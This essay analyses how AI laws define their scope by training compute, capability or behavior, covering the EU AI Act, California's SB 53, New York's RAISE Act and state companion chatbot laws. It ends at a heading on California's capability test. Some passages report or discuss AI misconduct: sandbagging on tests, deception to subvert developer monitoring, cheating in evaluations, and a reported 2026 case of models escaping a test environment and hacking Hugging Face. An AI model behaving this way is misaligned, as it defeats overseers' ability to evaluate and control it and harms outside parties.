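# Defining regulated AI systems by observable behavior rather than capability or compute

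## What a legal definition of AI has to do

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to state which systems it covers. Lawyers call the clause that does this the scope definition, and a company has no duties under the law for a product that falls outside it. Legislators have defined scope by the amount of computation used to train a system, by what the system can do, and by the purpose for which a company sells it. In 2025 and 2026, American states and China adopted laws for chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners, and these laws define scope by how a system behaves towards the people who talk to it.

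In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) divides a law's scope into what it regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when it starts to apply. Most of the difficulty with AI is in defining what the law regulates. Schuett also distinguishes the scope clause ("this regulation applies to AI") from the definition of its key term ("AI means ..."), which drafters tend to conflate. A legislature should use a term in the scope clause only if it can define that term well, and Schuett argues that nobody has defined "AI" well.

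The exact wording of US federal statutes has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of courts deferring to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative staff (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), concludes that Congress must now get its definitions right in the statute because it can no longer rely on agencies to fix them. The ruling affects state laws less directly, and most American rules on chatbots are state laws.

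### Four families of definitions

Nearly every legal definition of AI derives from one of four texts, according to Cavello and colleagues. The oldest, the American defense authorization act of 2018, gives five alternative descriptions of AI, including systems that learn from data and systems "designed to think or act like a human". One of the five could cover basic statistical models. The Department of Defense needed a common vocabulary for coordinating programs and justifying budgets, and a broad definition does little harm for those purposes. It does more harm in regulation, where later drafters have also used the text.

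The second family of definitions comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Its 2019 definition described a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The 2023 revision describes a system that infers from its inputs how to produce such outputs, and adds content to the list of outputs. The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's AI Act of 2024 use close variants of the revised wording. Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the handbook's entry on the revised text, objects that it covers ordinary weather forecasting, in which physics equations turn sensor readings into forecasts that farmers act on.

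A third type of definition focuses on the decision being made and specifies little about the technology. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that Congress never passed, covered "automated decision systems" that affect consumers, whether they used machine learning or simple statistics. Ben Winters points out in the handbook that a company could escape coverage by describing its process as less automated than it was. The newest type of definition covers general-purpose AI. European legislators had built their draft around each system's intended purpose. After ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, appeared in late 2022, they added a separate category for models that can serve many purposes.

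These laws often use terms other than "AI" to determine which systems they regulate. Colorado's legislators adopted the broad OECD wording, then attached the main duties to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that companies use for consequential decisions about such things as jobs, housing or credit. Nicholas Garcia, one of the handbook's editors, concludes that if these companion terms determine what a law covers, a legislature can sometimes leave AI undefined and regulate the harm directly, whatever tool causes it.

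### Model, system and service

Whichever family a drafter borrows from, the definition has to specify which object it covers, and a chatbot contains several. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable boundary. The model is the set of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) together with the architecture that determines how to compute with them. The system is one or more models plus an interface and the configuration that joins the parts. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and any database the chatbot consults while answering therefore belong to the system, not the model. A small add-on set of parameters from later training belongs to the model. The EU AI Act's recitals likewise state that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

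The service is the system as a company offers it to the public, with a name, terms of use and perhaps a subscription. The developer trains the model, the operator makes the chatbot available, and the user talks to it. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT. The terms for these roles vary by statute, and Colorado's "deployer" is roughly an operator.

Where the boundary is drawn can matter in a criminal case. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two people behind AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. They argued that the ability to write sexual text was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. According to Sun and colleagues, the court treated the system prompts, safety settings and interaction design as evidence that the defendants had shaped the chatbot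 to produce explicit conversations. In the terms used here they were operators, and the court held them responsible for what the system did, rejecting their defense based on the model's abilities.

A rule that targets the wrong layer of an AI system can leave a gap. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in 2023, it was concerned partly about personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, but its order applied to the service. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures and user controls, but the company did not publicly clarify whether it had removed the data from what the model had learned. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for the most advanced models, instead defines what it regulates at the level of the model. Miranda Bogen notes in the Aspen handbook that this definition may not cover the filters and other parts that turn a model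 into a product.

### What a definition can test

Once the object is settled, the drafter needs a fact about it that decides whether the law applies. Four kinds are in use.

Training compute is the simplest basis for a legal definition. SB 53 covers a model if its developer trained it with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The EU AI Act defines general-purpose models by capability, requiring that they be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The act also uses intended purpose. A person who changes "the intended purpose of an AI system" so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The 2019 automated-decision bill is an early example of a definition based on behavior, meaning what a system does. It refers to a process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making, that impacts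 consumers". That wording describes a function in a business. The companion chatbot laws go further and describe how a system behaves in conversation.

Capability and behavior are easy to confuse, because in both cases someone types something into the system and looks at what comes out. The difference lies in which inputs count. Write P(b|x) for the probability that the system's output shows behavior b when it receives input x. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. One can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query and counting the share that show b. Then:

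- A system is capable of b if P(b|x) is high for at least one permitted input x.
- A system behaves in way b if the average of P(b|x), over the inputs it receives in real use, exceeds a set level t.

Capability is thus a maximum, while behavior is an average. How capable a model is depends heavily on what "permitted" covers in the first line. If it includes every way of getting around a model's refusals, most large models are capable of most kinds of text. Jones and colleagues found that even queries a model almost always refuses often have a small chance of success, so capability is a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how high the probability must be to count.

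Suppose a general-purpose assistant plays a romantic partner in 95% of trials when a user asks it to, and 1 conversation in 1,000 contains such a request. The assistant clearly has the capability, but if it never takes up the role unasked, it plays a romantic partner in only about 0.1% of conversations (0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095). If the same model, unchanged, runs in an app that sells virtual partners, where 900 conversations in 1,000 contain the request, the rate rises to 85.5%. The two products would get the same result on a capability test but very different results on a behavior test.

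The example is sensitive to its assumption about unasked role-play. If the assistant slid into the role in just 0.2% of the conversations where nobody had requested it, those cases would outnumber the requested ones by two to one. Even a rate of 0.095% comes to 9,500 conversations a day if the assistant has ten million. Jones and colleagues distinguish the share of queries that routinely elicit a behavior from the chance that it appears at least once across all queries. In the example, that chance is already about 61% after 1,000 conversations. A legislature should look at the chance of at least one occurrence if it wants to forbid an output altogether, and at the share of queries if it wants to pick out a kind of product.

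Researchers who evaluate AI systems distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and note that the EU's code of practice suggests considering both. There is some evidence that measuring propensity is useful. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) used prompts to push six families of language models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge. Capability and propensity scores together predicted the models' performance better than either did alone. The gain was uneven, and Romero, Li and colleagues report that it appeared for answering beyond one's knowledge, on benchmarks where many questions had no answer in the text supplied.

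A propensity still differs from behavior as defined above. It is a system's tendency to act in a certain way, whereas the behavior rate also depends on what people ask of the system. The assistant and the virtual-partner app could have the same propensity but different behavior rates, only because their customers ask for different things.

### Yardsticks for a good definition

Schuett gives six requirements for judging any of the four tests, and traces most of them to higher-ranking law. A definition must not be over-inclusive, meaning that it covers cases that don't need regulation given the law's aim. In the EU, this follows from the principle of proportionality. It must also not be under-inclusive, because a law that misses cases it was meant for will be ineffective. It must be precise and understandable. Here Schuett cites the European principle of legal certainty and the American vagueness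 doctrine, under which a statute fails if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". The last two requirements are matters of good drafting. A definition should be practicable, so that someone can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have, and flexible enough to still apply when the technology changes.

The term "AI" is a poor way to define a law's scope. Its usual definitions include harmless game-playing programs. Some also exclude dangerous systems. For example, if AI means a machine that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognize pedestrians is not AI. Schuett proposes starting with the risk that a law should reduce and defining the law's scope by the main causes of that risk. He sorts these causes into technical approach (how a system is made), application (what people use it for) and capability (what it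 can do), and scores each type of definition. "Yes" means that definitions of that type meet the requirement.

| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
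| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

No column has a perfect score, so Schuett recommends combining elements. His example is a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning, a method that trains on labeled examples. He admits that the scores are subjective, and the "yes" for the precision of capabilities seems generous today. He illustrates capabilities with the ability to move physical objects, which a machine either has or lacks. But whether a language model "can" give dangerous instructions depends on the prompt and the number of attempts.

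Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree and that "AI" is a very vague term, in response to the common objection that courts deal with vague words all the time. Judges would face the same problem if the term were left to them, because their definition would have to meet the same requirements.

Schuett's table has no column for behavior, but he quotes with approval the legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, who want "rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior" rather than a legal test of whether a car is a robot. A behavioral definition has clear appeal by his criteria because, if the harm comes from what a chatbot does to its users, a definition based on that conduct should catch few harmless products and miss few harmful ones. Sun and colleagues also want legal definitions to describe what a system does rather than how it works, and to rest on features that an official can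 observe or document.

Precision and practicability are harder to achieve. A behavioral definition needs a description of b that two officials would apply in the same way, some idea of which conversations count, and a level t. If a statute gives no level, a court will have to choose one or decide that a single instance is enough. The operator also has to know by launch day whether the law applies. A developer can total its training compute before release, but the average that defines behavior is taken over real conversations, which only begin after launch.

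## Definitions by training compute and by capability

Developers rarely count the operations in a training run one by one. They estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. That makes 2 operations. In training, a second pass runs backward through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about 4 more. So:

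training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has a training compute of 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 10% below one of the EU's thresholds, 10^25 FLOP. Training the same model on 16.7 trillion tokens would reach that threshold.

Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those parameters count in estimating training compute. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion at a time takes about as much compute to train as the one above.

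A developer can check the estimate against its hardware records. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and it achieves 40% of that peak. The cluster then does 4 × 10^18 operations a second and needs 26 days to reach 9 × 10^24. Outsiders can do the same calculation, but they have to guess most of the numbers because most laboratories keep them secret for competitive reasons. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train the company's Claude models.

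The total also depends on which stages of training count. After the initial training run on text, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is trained to favor those that earn a high reward. California's SB 53 counts the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The recitals of the EU AI Act also include the computation for generating synthetic training data. Counting this extra computation can move a borderline model over a threshold. If the example model uses 2 operations per parameter to generate each token of an answer and 6 to learn from it, reinforcement learning on 1.25 trillion tokens adds the 10^24 FLOP that separated it from the EU threshold.

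### What each threshold triggers

The EU has two main compute thresholds. The lower one comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The criterion is indicative, so a model above the line that only transcribes speech still falls outside the category. The provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. (The guidelines also use compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.)

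The EU AI Act sets the higher threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so classes it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

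A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that the model exceptionally "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks". The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission can reject the argument. If the Commission designates the model anyway, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

California has no comparable procedure. Under SB 53, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, whatever it can do. Its developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and notify the state of certain incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

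The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold combining 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, a law firm's summary, the governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

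| Rule | Training compute | Effect of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus generation of language, images or video | The model normally counts as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Frontier model; further duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Frontier model; main duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |

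These thresholds may change. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold without new legislation, and SB 53 requires a California agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027. Anthropic supported SB 53 with 10^26 as a starting point, but McCandlish said the company has been proposing a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

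### The case for counting operations

The main advantage of defining regulated systems by training compute is that a company knows roughly how much a model will use before training starts, because it has to reserve chips months ahead. It can then prepare its tests and documents during training.

Compute is also easy to check. A regulator with access to the company's records can calculate it by multiplying a few numbers, and two regulators should get nearly the same answer. They don't have to choose prompts or judge the model's replies. Compute meets Schuett's criteria of precision and practicability far better than any other test.

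A high threshold also exempts most companies. The cluster in the example above would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. The writer Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had told him its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). A university group or small business that adapts an existing model will rarely come near the threshold.

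Training compute is relevant to risk because it is related to capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and they estimated both by finding the values that best fitted all the scores together. They did not use compute data in this step, but the capability estimates still rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

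Their average estimate is that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability if the training methods stay the same. For comparison, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds therefore amounts to only about eight months of progress at the frontier.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

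The relationship between training compute and capability holds only while the methods stay the same, and methods were improving quickly even before language models. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later methods needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 each year.

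Ho and colleagues estimated the rate for language models with the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since these share their training methods. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average of 0.168. They then calculated b for each model at the frontier and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could hold capability constant and cut its compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

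This greatly weakens a fixed threshold. Suppose a legislature picks 10^26 operations because it worries about what a model trained at that scale can do. The table shows how much compute would produce the same capability in later years. The middle column uses an older estimate of about threefold a year, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites.

| Years after the law | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
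|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a capability that once took 10^26 operations falls below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 15 months. At the threefold rate, this takes 25 months. A developer that always stays just under a compute threshold also gains about 0.3 units of capability a year from better algorithms. In three years, that adds up to the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the developer never comes under the law.

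The sixfold figure is uncertain. The three LLaMA families gave very different values of k, and estimates of the yearly gain range from none to fiftyfold. The newest family gave the highest estimates, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. They also assumed that a new method helps small and large training runs equally. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains why this assumption can fail. In its invented example, a new architecture might reduce the compute needed by 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If many innovations work like that, the yearly factor near the legal thresholds could be higher than the average, and small developers would benefit less.

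As companies buy more chips, more of their models also exceed any fixed compute threshold. The threshold can then cover models that are unremarkable for their time while missing efficient models that are more capable than any the legislature had in mind.

By late 2026 the second problem affected the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the state of the art. A short post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts. Some of the most capable models of 2026 were therefore not frontier models under SB 53.

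Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, points out that Anthropic's largest models may well be exceptions that used more compute. One such model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer under SB 53, but the transparency reports and incident reports concern frontier models, so the developer's smaller models remain outside those rules. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover any model between the two.

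### Distillation and compute spent at use

Distillation, like efficient algorithms, can keep a capable model below a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher" model. The student learns from worked answers instead of raw text, and its own training run can use relatively little compute. Most of the compute was used earlier to train the teacher, perhaps at another company.

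Laws could count the compute behind a distilled model in several ways. The EU's rule on synthetic data suggests that the compute used to generate the teacher's answers counts toward the student's total, but this is usually small compared with the compute used to train the teacher. New York's legislature addressed distillation more directly. Its June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That rule would reach well-funded developers, but a regulator would have to establish where the training data came from. Ho and colleagues faced a similar difficulty and left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate, because the compute of the last training run is too poor a measure of what went into such a model.

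A developer can also use more compute after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. With 100 billion parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The extra operations don't add to the training total, so they don't change the model's legal status. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and identified reasoning models as the driver. Some of that gain comes from reinforcement learning, which the thresholds do count, so uncounted compute doesn't explain all of it.

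### Compute as a first filter, and rules for companies

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute should serve as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use better evidence to decide which duties apply. McCandlish similarly wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how far AI is speeding up research, along with the size of the training run.

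This reply works well for only some laws. A second stage can exempt a harmless model that the filter catches, but it can't correct the omission of a dangerous one unless the law provides another way to cover it. The EU AI Act allows both corrections, since a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 allows neither, so in California the first filter alone determines which models are covered, and the exact number matters far more.

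*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a more radical proposal, which is to regulate the companies that build models instead of the models themselves. Regulation would apply to a company based on a feature such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. The main advantage is that developers would usually not escape regulation by becoming more efficient, because a laboratory that learns to train the same model for a sixth of the cost will normally spend the savings on more research and stay above the threshold. Many risks also come from the company's conduct, for instance when it protects its models badly or uses an unreleased model inside its own systems.

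Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a further reason to look beyond single training runs. Software progress requires people or AI systems to think of ideas and compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone raises the rate of progress by about 37%, even if no single run gets larger. Tadepalli concludes that this favors rules on research compute. A law that counts only the operations that went into a finished model leaves out most of the experiments used to test ideas.

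Existing laws already borrow from the company-based approach. In the Aspen handbook by Cavello and colleagues, Eleanor Tursman describes the EU's compute thresholds as a way to capture specific major AI companies, and compares them to the 45 million monthly users that make a website a "very large" platform under the Digital Services Act. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record on regulation by pointing to exemptions for smaller companies in many of the rules it had supported. But the revenue test in SB 53 differs from a real company-based rule because it only narrows the group of companies that already meet the compute test. A company with $10 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations is not covered.

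Company-based rules also misclassify some firms. A small firm that distills a dangerous model falls below any spending threshold, while a rich company with harmless products may exceed it. Revenue is an especially poor measure for a young laboratory funded by investors. California still has some choices to make about which companies its rules should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, includes this question among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

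### Testing for capability directly

Legislators who care about capability could test for it directly instead of measuring compute. The EU does this in principle. Its act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Training compute above the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities.

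The definition is relative to the frontier, which Ho and colleagues estimate moves each year by about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Read literally, the definition means that a model can have high-impact capabilities at its release and lose them a year later only because competitors have overtaken it, even though it could still help a criminal as much as before. A relative standard suits a law meant for the newest and least understood models, but not one meant to stop a particular harm.

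"Match or exceed" also presupposes that one can rank models. Ho and colleagues could predict most benchmark scores from a single number per model, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. For Google's Gemini models, it was often the reverse. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to such scales more generally because nobody has a unit of AI capability that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree does on a thermometer. A regulator could still say that one model beats another at a given task, but would struggle to say that a model is 10% short of the frontier.

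Annex XIII of the act lists seven criteria for models that the Commission designates itself. Three of them, the number of parameters, the training data and the compute, measure what went into the model. Two others concern the model itself: the kinds of input and output it handles, and its results on benchmarks and evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The last two measure reach through the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the European market, which the act presumes once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The EU's alternative to the compute threshold is therefore still largely about size and popularity, and it gives no weights for combining the criteria.

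Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, might offer a compromise between measuring compute and running a full battery of tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it to set common limits on development. Kaplan considers it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limits, because it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, yet scored 137 against o3's 149. The evaluation setups differed, so small gaps mean little, but a law based on pretraining loss would have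 ranked GPT-4.5 above the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that such a law could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has risks of its own.

That leaves direct tests, which depend on elicitation, or getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers start with a task that stands in for the harm, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. They try different instructions, give the model tools and let it make many attempts. A model may refuse a dangerous request that it could fulfill, so testers may also use a version without refusal training or fine-tune the model on examples of the task. Scores can change a good deal from one setup to another. Ho and colleagues list the prompt, the surrounding software and the compute used per answer among the factors that affect benchmark results.

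The risk of some harms depends on how much a model adds to what people can already do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an assessment in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and others without. The difference in their success rates is the model's contribution. Such a study tests the danger more directly than exam questions do, but it is slow and needs recruits, supervision and safe substitutes for the dangerous steps.

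Testing can prove that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one. A model has a capability if even one permitted input brings out the behavior, and testers can try only a tiny share of all inputs. The model may also fail by chance on the inputs they do try. With a true success rate of 1%, it would still fail 300 out of 300 attempts about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Such a result is therefore compatible with a success rate of nearly 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 successes in a million attempts by users.

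A model that fails a test may also pass it later if someone finds a better prompt or connects the model to new tools, or if the developer continues training it. A model that recognizes a test may perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A careful tester can therefore report only that the model failed under certain conditions and with a certain amount of testing effort.

If a law applies only to models with a certain capability, developers have an incentive to test for it poorly. The developer knows its model best and would normally run the tests, but the less effort it puts into eliciting the capability, the more likely it is to stay outside the law. Training compute doesn't have this problem, because measuring it badly doesn't lower it. A legislature that uses a capability test, or the phrase "capable of" that also appears in some chatbot laws, would have to specify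 how much effort the tests require or let someone other than the developer run them. Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development takes the second approach by giving independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes. It combines evaluations of the finished model with a check on whether the model can escape monitoring.

### Conduct clauses in the frontier laws

Compute determines which models the American frontier laws cover, but some of the duties depend on what a covered model does. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law lists four kinds of incident, including unauthorized access to, modification of, or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or bodily injury, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and "loss of control of a frontier model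 causing death or bodily injury".

The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer. The clause doesn't apply if the deception happens during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the deception must also show that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

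The exception for evaluations separates capability from behavior in statutory language. If testers set up a situation to find out whether a model can deceive them and it does, they have learned about a capability, and the developer has nothing to report under this clause. If the model deceives the developer during ordinary work, that is an incident. The line may be hard to draw in practice. For example, a model might cheat in an evaluation of something else, such as its programming skills. Under the clause's wording, that would count as an incident because nobody designed the test to elicit deception.

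The term "catastrophic risk" also depends on conduct. It refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and to which the model contributed in one of several ways. The model may have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may have carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Or it may have been "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". These criteria describe behavior, but few events will ever meet the high thresholds for harm. The EU AI Act instead defines a serious incident by the resulting harm, for example to a person's health or to critical infrastructure, regardless of what the AI system did to cause it.

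An AI agent could thus break into another company's computers, hurt nobody, cause a few million dollars of damage and meet none of the first three descriptions in SB 53. The fourth would apply only if the agent had also deceived its own developer. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 as a bill. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that a month after the hack, the company asked California to strengthen the law.

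According to IT之家, McCandlish instead said the incident escaped regulation because the law relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the incident clause was too narrow, California should drop the requirement of injury or massive damage for some kinds of conduct. If the models fell below the compute threshold, a better incident clause would have changed nothing, because under the law only a frontier model can cause a critical safety incident.

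The early version of New York's RAISE Act had a much wider conduct clause. Its list of safety incidents included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", even if no one was hurt, as long as the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". An unprompted break-in would plausibly have qualified. Many trivial events might also have qualified if a company applied only the first phrase, since AI agents routinely take steps that no user has asked for. The second phrase was needed to exclude those events, and it would have left each developer to judge, within the 72 hours the bill allowed for a report, how strongly a strange behavior indicated an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act follows California's approach and requires reports of critical safety incidents, still within 72 hours.

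## How American companion chatbot laws define behavior

In the frontier laws, descriptions of conduct mostly determine when a developer has to file a report. The companion chatbot laws use such descriptions to define their scope, so the descriptions can determine whether a company has any duties at all. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count twelve states with companion chatbot laws. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

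Few of these definitions are entirely behavioral. A single sentence may combine purpose, capability and behavior, and whether the law covers a given product often depends on which element controls the others.

### New York's three acts

New York adopted its law in May 2025, five months before California. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), covers an "AI companion", which is a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user" by three acts:

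- It retains information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalize the interaction and keep the user engaged.
- It asks "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond a direct response to the user.
- It sustains a dialogue about matters personal to the user.

"Designed to simulate" is a purpose clause. The law covers platonic interactions and companionship as well as romantic relationships. The three acts are mostly behavior, and an official could look for the last two in chat logs. The first act also includes a small purpose test, since a company that stores conversations only to investigate fraud does not retain them to personalize anything.

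The acts are joined by "and", so a system has to perform all three. Many assistants now have memory, and users bring personal matters to almost any chatbot, so the second act, asking unprompted questions about emotions, excludes the most systems. An app that opens the day by asking whether the user still feels lonely clearly performs this act. An assistant that rewrites a user's email to their boss and then asks whether they are nervous about the meeting is a harder case. The user asked for the email but not for the question, so on a literal reading the question counts.

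The law also doesn't specify how often a system must do this. If an assistant adds such a question to one reply in 1,000, a user who gets 20 replies a day has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one over 30 days (1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 0.45). If a single question is enough, many warm assistants with memory will perform the second act for some users.

The word "designed" may prevent that result, because a rare slip is hardly part of a design. But a court could read the word in two ways. It could require proof that the company intended the chatbot to form relationships through these three acts, which would make the company's internal documents important evidence. Or it could treat regularly performing the acts as enough to show such a design, and cover any system that does so. Only the second reading brings New York's law close to a behavioral definition.

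### California's capability test

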